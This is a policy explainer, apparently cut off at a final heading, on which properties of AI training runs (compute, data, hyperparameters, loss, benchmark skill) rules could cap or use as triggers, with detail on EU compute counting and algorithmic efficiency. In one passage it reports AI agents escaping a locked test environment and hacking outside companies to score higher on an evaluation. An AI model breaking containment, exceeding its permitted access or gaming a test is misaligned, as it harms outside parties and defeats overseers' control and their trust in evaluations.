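# Which properties of an AI training run could be limited by rules

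## What a rule on a training run can limit

A training run is the whole process that produces an AI model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The largest runs use a great many specialised chips for weeks or months and produce a file of numbers that anyone who obtains it can copy. Three American states have passed laws covering the companies that carry out such runs, and in 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits on how fast or how far the technology should advance. A rule could limit the amount of computation, the content of the training data, some setting in the training method or the skill of the finished model, and these options differ considerably in how well they would work.

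Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, argues for regulating training runs rather than waiting to police the use of finished models. Once a model exists, people can copy it undetected and run it on consumer hardware, so enforcement would mean surveillance of private citizens' computers. A large training run needs so many chips that mostly only sizable organisations attempt one, and it leaves a physical footprint. Shavit concedes that the argument holds only while the most dangerous models need large runs. A rule on large runs would miss small models and low-compute further training of existing large models, both of which can also do serious harm.

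### The stages of a run

The developer first chooses the model's size and its training data. Size is the number of weights, the adjustable numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The data are mostly text, which software splits into tokens, each a word or part of one. Model size is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose rather than one learned in training. Other hyperparameters include the number of tokens the model will be trained on, the size of each correction to the weights, and the share of training that uses reinforcement learning, a method used later in training.

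The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of data. For each passage, it assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that did follow more probable. Shavit (2023) described hundreds or thousands of chips performing thousands or millions of these updates.

Loss measures the size of the model's error. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is zero if that probability was 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Pretraining loss is the average of this error over held-out text, which the developer kept out of the training data. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Its perplexity, the exponential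 of the loss, would be 2, the same as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity.

A training run consists of arithmetic operations that can be counted. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and the total number used to produce a model is its training compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP each (a one followed by 26 zeros), and many of them far fewer, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

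A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is everything the developer does to the weights after that. Some of it is fine-tuning, for instance on examples of good answers. A growing part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of checks, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki treats post-training as drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created, but acknowledges that newer algorithms can blur the line between the two. This makes rules harder to draft, because a limit on one stage needs an agreed point at which that stage ends.

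Finally, the developer tests the trained model, usually on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a scoring rule. Developers can also test intermediate copies during the run. A score depends on both the model and elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance. Better tools or more attempts at each task can raise a model's score without changing its weights.

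### The candidate quantities

Shavit lists five things that a Verifier, the outside party that checks whether a developer has kept a rule, could learn by monitoring training: total training compute, properties of the data, properties of the hyperparameters, performance on benchmarks, and combinations of these.

Compute and data are inputs to a training run. A rule on compute concerns how much computation goes into the model, and a rule on data concerns what the model learns from, such as whether a language model's training text contains code for exploiting security flaws (Shavit's example). Hyperparameters describe the training process. Shavit's example is the fraction of training steps that use RL, and the choice of training method can also go in this category. Benchmark performance is an output. Shavit would include interactive tests, in which examiners fine-tune the model on a task before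 measuring how well it does, because a model may be capable of more than it shows at first.

The list does not include pretraining loss, which has since become the most disputed quantity. Pretraining loss is also an output, but only of the first stage. The developer can measure it midway through the run, before most of the post-training that makes a model useful.

A rule can combine several of these properties. In Shavit's example, a model trained with more than a set number of FLOP of RL on writing code must not score above a set level on named benchmarks. Exceeding only one of the two limits would not break the rule.

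In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) says limiting inputs is appealing because they are easy to measure and agree on, but he also thinks they are fairly easy to game. Outputs are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to determine precisely.

Some proposals limit companies, though they can look like limits on training runs. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring a developer to use at least about 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and perhaps 25% for safety research whose code and outputs it publishes. They also consider barring companies from automating AI research with any model that finished training less than about nine months earlier. Such rules would slow the field, in the case of the 70% rule by leaving less compute for training, but they wouldn't set a limit on any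 single run.

### Caps and trigger thresholds

The number in a rule can be a cap, which a training run may not exceed, or a trigger threshold, above which the run may go ahead but duties apply, such as reporting the run or testing the model. Shavit's examples of rules include both. Rules that require developers to report large runs, or to add safety mitigations to a model that would otherwise pose a severe risk of accidents, use trigger thresholds. A ban sets a cap, and a requirement of prior approval works as a cap that a regulator can lift.

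Most rules in force trigger obligations for developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315) as transparency legislation. Such laws require developers to disclose information but do not limit training. Amodei has called for more binding regulation, modeled on that of the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory technical testing of the most advanced models.

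Most proposals to slow development are caps, though few are meant to be permanent. Pachocki's cap would hold until researchers reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and a further limit would then follow. Leicht distinguishes safety gates, which are standards that developers must meet before continuing, from speed limits, which restrict how much progress may happen at a time. A cap that rises on a fixed schedule would be a speed limit, while one that rises on proof of safety would be a safety gate.

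The quantity used for a cap must be a better measure of danger than one used for a trigger. If a trigger threshold is too low, the developer of a harmless model does some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a cap that is too low stops useful work. If a trigger threshold is too high, the regulator misses a warning, whereas a cap that is too high makes a dangerous model appear officially permitted. Because of the money at stake, developers also have a much stronger reason under a cap to lower the measured quantity without reducing the danger.

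### Four questions for every quantity

Whether the number serves as a cap or a trigger, the same questions apply:

1. Does the quantity track the danger?
2. Can anyone measure it exactly?
3. Is its value known before, during or after the run?
4. Can an outsider check it without learning trade secrets?

Every property that a rule could limit is only a proxy for danger. Shavit calls compute a proven indicator of capability, but adds that the forecasting methods of 2023 could not reliably predict what a model would be able to do in practice. Capability is also only part of the danger. Training a model for crime takes the same hardware as training one for social benefit, and at most the code and data differ. Lifland and colleagues regard both capability caps and compute allocations as imperfect proxies. Ideally, they would have regulators limit risk directly, with third-party assessors judging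 whether a company stays below, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. They acknowledge that such a judgement is subjective, which makes the rule easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse. A FLOP count leaves far less room for opinion, but it is a much weaker measure of risk.

Skill is hard to measure precisely. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured in the hours a human programmer would need. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few tasks that could help set an upper bound. If the law had set a cap of 24 hours, that measurement could not have shown whether the model exceeded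 it.

A developer can respect a limit only if it knows where it stands, so it matters when each property can be measured. The developer can plan compute and select data before the run begins, and it can watch the loss during pretraining. It can measure the finished model's skill only at the end, when what the rule was meant to prevent may already exist. Testing can also be dangerous, and a limit on a property that can be measured only by testing the final model offers no protection against an accident during those tests. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

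Shavit's approach to checking compliance assumes that a developer may gain from cheating but will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. The Verifier must therefore see enough to detect violations the developer is trying to hide. Yet the weights, data and hyperparameters are valuable property, and a developer will resist any inspection likely to leak them to competitors or foreign governments. Shavit proposes a monitoring system built on chip logs and stored training records. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators in each company with the access of an employee, much as some banks have supervisors working among their staff. These evaluators would learn the company's secrets and be trusted to keep them. Even a single number can be sensitive. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that leading developers usually guard figures such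 as pretraining loss closely.

### Why the choice became urgent in 2026

In 2026, people inside the leading AI companies began to ask for limits. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents, more than 1,200 employees of the main developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind the three state laws sent a letter urging the companies to agree on a pacing framework at once (New York State Assembly 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), published the same month, proposed that companies in democracies coordinate on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei cited the July incident and a sharp acceleration in progress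 since about the summer, attributing the acceleration mainly to AI's growing role in building its successors. METR's later investigation at Anthropic supported the claim of acceleration, finding that capabilities there were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September, was milder. It committed the signatories to internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and board oversight, but created no new regulatory requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

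In mid-November Leicht was still complaining that no one knew what pacing meant. Pachocki suggested one meaning in an essay on 22 November, common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, but Mint observed that he gave no first limit or date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea and linked it to the accord, under which the companies had agreed to develop safety standards together. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined federal legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and within hours Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. On 4 December Kaplan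 replied to Pachocki that pretraining loss would not work as a limit by itself and argued for a set of measures instead.

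## How total compute is counted

Developers estimate the total compute of a training run rather than counting each operation. They use numbers they already have, either the size of the model and its data or the number of chips and how long they ran. Both methods give the amount of work in FLOP, whereas chip makers advertise a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

### Counting from the model and its data

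When a model reads a token, each weight multiplies one number and the result goes into a running sum. That makes two FLOP per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, in which the software works out how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four FLOP per weight. A run therefore needs about six FLOP for every weight and every token:

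C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of weights (researchers usually call them parameters) and D is the number of tokens the model reads in training.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The team designed Chinchilla to match the budget of an older model, Gopher, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2% below the formula's result. The formula is less accurate for Gopher itself, which had 280 billion parameters and roughly 300 billion training tokens. It gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eighth too low.

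The formula is a shortcut that leaves out some of the work, including relating each token to the others in the same passage, which takes more computation as the passage gets longer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), written to help developers apply the EU's AI Act, suggest the formula only for models in which that extra work is negligible.

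The inputs to a compute count also need definitions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found three defensible parameter counts for the models behind the Chinchilla research, differing by as much as 15.2%. The disagreement barely affected the scientific conclusions, but an error in the parameter count produces a proportional error in total compute.

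D has to count a token every time the model trains on it. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trains on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. The Commission counts this as about 10 trillion tokens, which gives 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting only distinct tokens would make the result 164 times smaller. Sources also differ in how they count operations. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, to match how manufacturers report chip speeds, but some sources count the pair as one. Mixing the conventions changes a total by a factor of two.

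### Counting from the hardware

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that it achieves. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, an H100 can therefore perform at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, and real workloads almost never sustain that rate. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

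At full speed, an H100 would do about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so Chinchilla's 5.76 × 10²³ training FLOP would take about 6,700 H100-days. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, they would take nearly 17,000 H100-days, or about 17 days on a thousand chips.

Chips and hours are easy to count, but utilisation is often a guess. In another of the European Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, whereas 40% would have given 5.3 × 10²³. The example also shows why a rule on model size would be a poor substitute for one on compute. The model had only a billion parameters, but by the Commission's estimate it took more compute to train than Chinchilla, which is 70 times larger.

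The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, calls the model-based method more precise and often preferable. It also accepts the hardware method, for instance as a first pass to identify models near a threshold that need a more careful count. The Commission lets developers choose either method. Applying either formula to an unusual design, or to a run with several different stages, takes some judgement. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research service, includes a call for standard methods.

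### What a counting rule must settle

The formulas describe a simple run, in which one model is trained in a single pass through one body of text and every weight is used for every token. Modern runs differ from this in several ways, some of which can change the total far more than any arithmetic error.

The count depends partly on the model's design. A dense model like Chinchilla uses every weight for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so most of its weights are unused for that token. As Hoffmann and colleagues note, this allows models of more than a trillion parameters that need relatively few FLOP for their size. Suppose such a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if all the parameters are counted and 3 × 10²⁴ if only the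 active ones are. The second figure is a twentieth of the first and much closer to the computation the chips performed.

The count also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Chips process less precise numbers faster, and an H100 does roughly twice as many eight-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If a rule counts all operations equally, a developer who switches from 16-bit to eight-bit arithmetic can reach the limit in about half the time. If the rule weights operations by the number of bits, an eight-bit run counts half as much as it would under equal counting. Anyone using the hardware formula also has to use the peak speed for the run's precision, because applying the 16-bit figure to an eight-bit run would give about half the correct estimate.

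Whether to count recomputed steps matters less. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard the results and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two FLOP per weight per token to the usual six, so including recomputation raises the total by up to a third. Recomputation also makes the two methods give different totals. If chips run at 40% of peak and a quarter of that work is recomputation, the model-based formula counts only the work equal to 30% of peak.

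Total compute also depends on whether abandoned runs are counted. Developers try out different versions of a model and drop most of them. A developer that trains five versions with the same amount of compute each and releases one could report either the compute used for that version or five times as much.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar question about discarded text, because the software may train the model on only some of its attempts. Writing a token takes a forward pass, which is two FLOP per weight, while training on it takes six. If the model trains on everything it writes, counting the writing adds a third to the compute for this stage. If it trains on one attempt in ten, it writes ten tokens for every token used in training. The stage then takes 26 FLOP per weight for each token used in training, more than four times the six counted if the writing is left out.

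The training text may also come from another model. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose a student with 70 billion parameters trains on a trillion tokens generated by a dense teacher ten times its size. Training the student takes 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating the text takes 1.4 × 10²⁴. If the teacher was trained on 14 trillion tokens, that took another 5.9 × 10²⁵. The total for the same student can therefore vary more than a hundredfold, from 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP if the rule counts only the student's training, to 1.8 × 10²⁴ if it also counts generating the text, to 6.1 × 10²⁵ if it counts training the teacher as well.

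The last choice is how to count compute when a company fine-tunes an existing model, possibly one that another company trained. A rule could count only the additional training, all the training the model has ever received, or nothing. Epoch AI includes the pretraining of any base model in its database totals and records fine-tuning in a separate column.

Choices about what to count used to matter much less. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when EU legislators were drafting the AI Act. Leaving out everything else would have lowered the total by 10% at most. Developers have since come to rely on distillation, synthetic data and post-training for reasoning, which can use a lot of compute and often go uncounted.

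### How the European Union counts

The AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching it takes about 293,000 chip-days on H100s at 40% utilisation, or about a month on 10,000 chips. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has capabilities that match those of the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, but must supply the evidence and meet the obligations in the meantime.

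Under the Act, compute is "cumulative" and includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give more detail. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The table compares the guidelines with the forum's recommendations.

| Choice | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
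|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts models | Count the operations in each pass | No specific rule, but developers may ignore the small routing network |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Count every operation equally | Count every operation equally |
| Recomputed steps | Leave out | Leave out |
| Abandoned runs | Leave out if they helped only through lessons people learned | Leave out |
| Private synthetic data | Count the writing, including discarded text | No rule |
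| Public synthetic data | Leave out the writing | No rule |
| Training of a teacher model | Leave out | No specific rule, but separately trained models count separately |
| Fine-tuning by another company | New duties above one third of the original compute | No rule |
| Tolerance | Estimate accurate to within 30% | Simplifications that change the total by less than 5% |

The European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data and keeps the best ten, and all 100 count because the developer needed them to find the ten. The Commission's guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning attempts by name, but these are also text that a model writes for its own training, so the same reasoning should apply. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out abandoned branches because, it argues,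 the final model does not explicitly include information from them. It has no rule for synthetic data, which is a large gap now that generating such data can take more compute than the training itself.

Unlike the forum, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a project uses, because developers could exploit exclusions for recomputation and discarded branches to report a lower total. Excluding recomputation is reasonable, since it saves memory without making the model more capable. The forum's case for excluding discarded branches is weaker, because developers often learn from a failed version how to build the next one. But if everything counts, whoever applies the rule must decide which model an experiment belongs to when several later models benefit from it.

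The Commission lets developers leave out compute that improves a model only "through lessons learnt by humans", such as research that leads to a more efficient training method. Read literally, this exemption would not cover an experiment from which an AI system drew the lesson. Such experiments matter more as AI takes over a larger share of AI research.

Treating public and private synthetic data differently could also cause problems. In the distillation example above, the student's total under the EU rules is 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the developer keeps the teacher's text private. If the developer publishes the text, the total falls to 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, even though the student is the same. The Commission exempts public synthetic text because, once it is on the public internet, nobody may be able to tell it from other public text. Few developers would give away valuable data just to avoid the paperwork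 that comes with a trigger threshold, but some might do so to stay under a cap.

The 30% tolerance is also easier to accept for a trigger than for a cap. Developers must report their totals to two significant figures, and the European Commission gives 2.3 × 10²⁵ as an example. With an error of up to 30%, the true figure could be from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵. A developer reporting 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith could be just over the threshold. The forum's 5% covers only the simplifications a developer deliberately makes in its arithmetic, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

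The guidelines also set a second, lower threshold, for which compute is counted differently. The European Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose, and so subject to basic documentation and copyright duties, if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For this threshold, developers count only the compute that directly updates the weights. This excludes the generation of synthetic data, so the same model can have two official totals. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the draft guidelines set this threshold at 10²² FLOP.

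### Models that another company modifies

The European Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pretraining run. Everything the original developer does to the model afterwards, including after release, adds to the same model's total compute. Another company that fine-tunes the model takes on a developer's obligations only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission judges this by whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

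For a model like Chinchilla, a third of its training compute would be 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train it on roughly 460 billion more tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications would currently qualify. It chose a fraction over a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. With a fixed limit, the owner of a small model could retrain it heavily without taking on new duties, while a modest update to a very large model might exceed it.

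A company may not know how much compute the original model took, since developers do not have to publish it. If the company cannot estimate the figure, the European Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other. If the original took 10²⁶ FLOP, a company that knows this may use 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP before it takes on new obligations, while one that cannot estimate it may use only a tenth of that.

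The test's weakness is that it measures how much compute a modification uses, while the danger may depend on what the modification does. As Shavit acknowledged, a small amount of further training can make a large model harmful, and such training would fall well below the one-third threshold.

### Has the threshold changed?

The 10²⁵ threshold and the guidelines' counting rules appear unchanged as of early December 2026, despite pressure to revise the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that in July 2025 the Commission was planning to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher number, to ease the burden on their own companies. By February 2026 the Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according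 to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

The Commission had still not committed to a change in April. That month, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but the amendment mainly postponed rules for high-risk applications, and the obligations for general-purpose models continued as planned (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Since 2 August, the Commission has also been able to fine developers who break these obligations (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

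Some American states also use compute thresholds, combined with a test of the developer's revenue. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* points out that all these thresholds currently depend on what developers report about themselves.

### When the number is known

Developers can plan compute before a run because, as Hoffmann and colleagues observe, a team often has a set number of chips for a set time. EU legislators relied on this when they wrote the AI Act. The European Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the Commission expects notice within two weeks, so it can learn about a model before the model exists.

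The developer can also follow the count during the run. Each token adds the same amount, about 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP in Chinchilla's case, so a run that is halfway through its data has used half its compute. A developer working under a cap could calculate in advance how many tokens it can train on. The count can only rise, so retesting or adjusting the model can't bring a run back under the limit.

Developers cannot plan an output of training this way. They can only forecast the final pretraining loss, and benchmark scores are even harder to predict.

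Post-training has made total compute harder to predict. A team may continue reinforcement learning as long as the model keeps improving, and it cannot know beforehand how many attempts it will discard. For this reason, the European Commission tells developers whose first estimate is below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to keep monitoring actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. A model that is below the threshold at release can pass it months later.

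## Why a fixed compute cap loosens

Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute, so a training run's planned compute does not determine how capable the model will be. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP permits a better model this year than it did last year.

### Why compute looked like the right thing to limit

The case for a compute cap rests on scaling laws, the regular relation between the size of a training run and the loss of the model that comes out of it. Hoffmann and colleagues, who built Chinchilla, fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 runs:

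L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no increase in scale removes. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. With ten times the compute, spread evenly over a larger model and more data, the loss falls to 1.86, and with ten times more again it falls to 1.81. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before, but the developer can predict the result before paying for the run.

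Skill at useful tasks also improves with scale, though less smoothly than loss does. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the rules then being prepared in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI. If that were the only path, a cap on compute would roughly cap capability.

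### Better algorithms

The formula describes one way of training at one moment, and a better method can reach the same loss with less compute. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* defines algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the compute needed to train a specific capability. In one of its examples, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat a three-year-old translation system on a standard English-to-French test with 61 times less training compute. In another, a program that played the board game Go matched its predecessor within a year using an eighth of the compute. Gains in image recognition were slower, with the compute needed for one level of performance halving about every 17 months.

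OpenAI compares this to inflation in reverse: a FLOP in 2019 could accomplish more than a FLOP in 2012, so anyone comparing the two years has to adjust the figures. Effective compute is the adjusted figure:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

Suppose training efficiency triples each year and a law caps training compute at 10²⁶ FLOP. After one year, a run at the cap produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the law passed. After three years, efficiency has grown by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, so a run at the cap produces a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. To hold capability at its original limit, the regulator would have to divide the cap by 27, to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

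Tripling is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy, and small differences in the rate compound quickly. The table sets it beside an assumed gain of 3.5 times a year:

| Years after the law passes | What a 10²⁶ cap permits if efficiency triples yearly | What it permits at 3.5 times a year | Cap that would hold capability level if efficiency triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
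| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 4.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

The last column shows why regulators can't simply keep lowering the number. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100 chips take nearly ten months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, which few organisations can manage. The same chips perform 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 11 days. As the cap falls, it reaches more companies and eventually universities, so the argument that only a handful of conspicuous projects need watching gets weaker every year.

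Falling prices for using AI models are a poor guide to how much training compute a given level of skill requires. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, in 2024 Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens of output from Claude 3.0 Opus and $15, four fifths less, for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it said did better on a number of benchmarks. But a company can cut its prices by serving a smaller model, buying cheaper chips or accepting a lower margin, and a smaller model may have taken more compute to train than the large one it replaced.

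A cap written in effective compute would tighten by itself as methods improved, but the efficiency gain is hard to measure. A developer would have to train models with the old and new methods at several sizes and find how much more compute the old method needs to reach the same result. Nobody would pay for this comparison on the largest runs, so developers would have to extrapolate from smaller ones. The measured gain also depends on which skill is tested, as OpenAI's examples show, and a verifier could not check it without learning the developer's best methods. Effective compute is a useful way to think about a cap, but it lacks the main advantage of the FLOP count, which is that two people using the same rule get about the same number.

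### Can a cap slow the algorithms too?

A cap would loosen more slowly if it also held back research that makes training more efficient, but researchers disagree about how much it would. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to develop each one and the speed of the hardware, then assessed which would have been possible under a cap. Half could have been developed even under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, or under a limit of eight H100s, which fit in a single server. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, among innovations that took significant resources, compute requirements doubled each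 year, so a cap might block more of the later ones.

The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports a much more hopeful view of limits. It assumes that new algorithms come from experiments, and that compute limits those experiments. Under that assumption, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable, since it excludes from the start the possibility that software improves itself without more hardware.

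The two results conflict less than they seem to. Barnett asks whether a compute ceiling would have made each experiment impossible, while the forecasting model projects what happens when the total supply of compute grows more slowly. A cap on the size of a training run doesn't reduce that supply. A company with 100,000 chips would still have all of them, and the obvious use for the idle ones is many smaller experiments on how to train more efficiently, so the cap could even speed up the research that makes it less effective.

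### Compute that moves elsewhere

Better algorithms, in the narrow sense, are only one reason a fixed compute cap loosens. Developers can also shift compute to uses where it is more effective, and some of those uses don't count as training compute.

A properly written rule counts reinforcement learning (RL) toward the compute cap, but RL changes how much capability a developer gets from that compute. Epoch AI notes that training models to reason often yields more capability per unit of compute than other kinds of post-training. A developer at its cap can move FLOP to RL from pretraining, where returns diminish as the scaling formula describes. This makes the model better at programming or mathematics without increasing total compute.

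A cap on training compute does not count the compute a model uses to reason when it answers a question. OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, were the first of a kind that writes out long reasoning before answering. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per weight, so a dense model with 70 billion weights uses 7 × 10¹³ FLOP on an answer of 500 tokens and 7 × 10¹⁵ on one of 50,000. The longer answer may be far better and takes a hundred times as much compute to produce, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases. Tools such as web search and code execution also add to what a model can do, as Epoch AI points out, without adding to its training compute.

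Capabilities have improved faster on most measures since these changes. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that since the first reasoning models came out, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models that do not reason. In a separate Epoch AI analysis, progress on three measures best fit a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, built from unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Heavier use of RL, longer reasoning and more compute at the time of use all arrived within a few months of each other, so nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed. The split matters for a compute cap, because the cap would include the RL compute but not the rest.

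Distillation lets a small student model benefit from its teacher's much larger training run. According to Understanding AI, the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis reported in December 2024 that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but had not released it. Instead, Anthropic reportedly used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers. Customers saw the smaller model improve a great deal but could not see the large run behind it.

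A strict cap would limit this use of distillation more than a trigger threshold does. Under a trigger, a developer can train the huge teacher, report it and then release any number of unreported students. A cap that binds everyone forbids the huge teacher, but developers could still distill from models that already exist when the cap takes effect and from models made in countries that have not joined. Distillation might also help companies with little compute of their own to keep up, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. If students could make up for most of such a gap, a compute cap would be a poor guide to which company has the more capable model.

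### Hooker's criticism and the "first filter"

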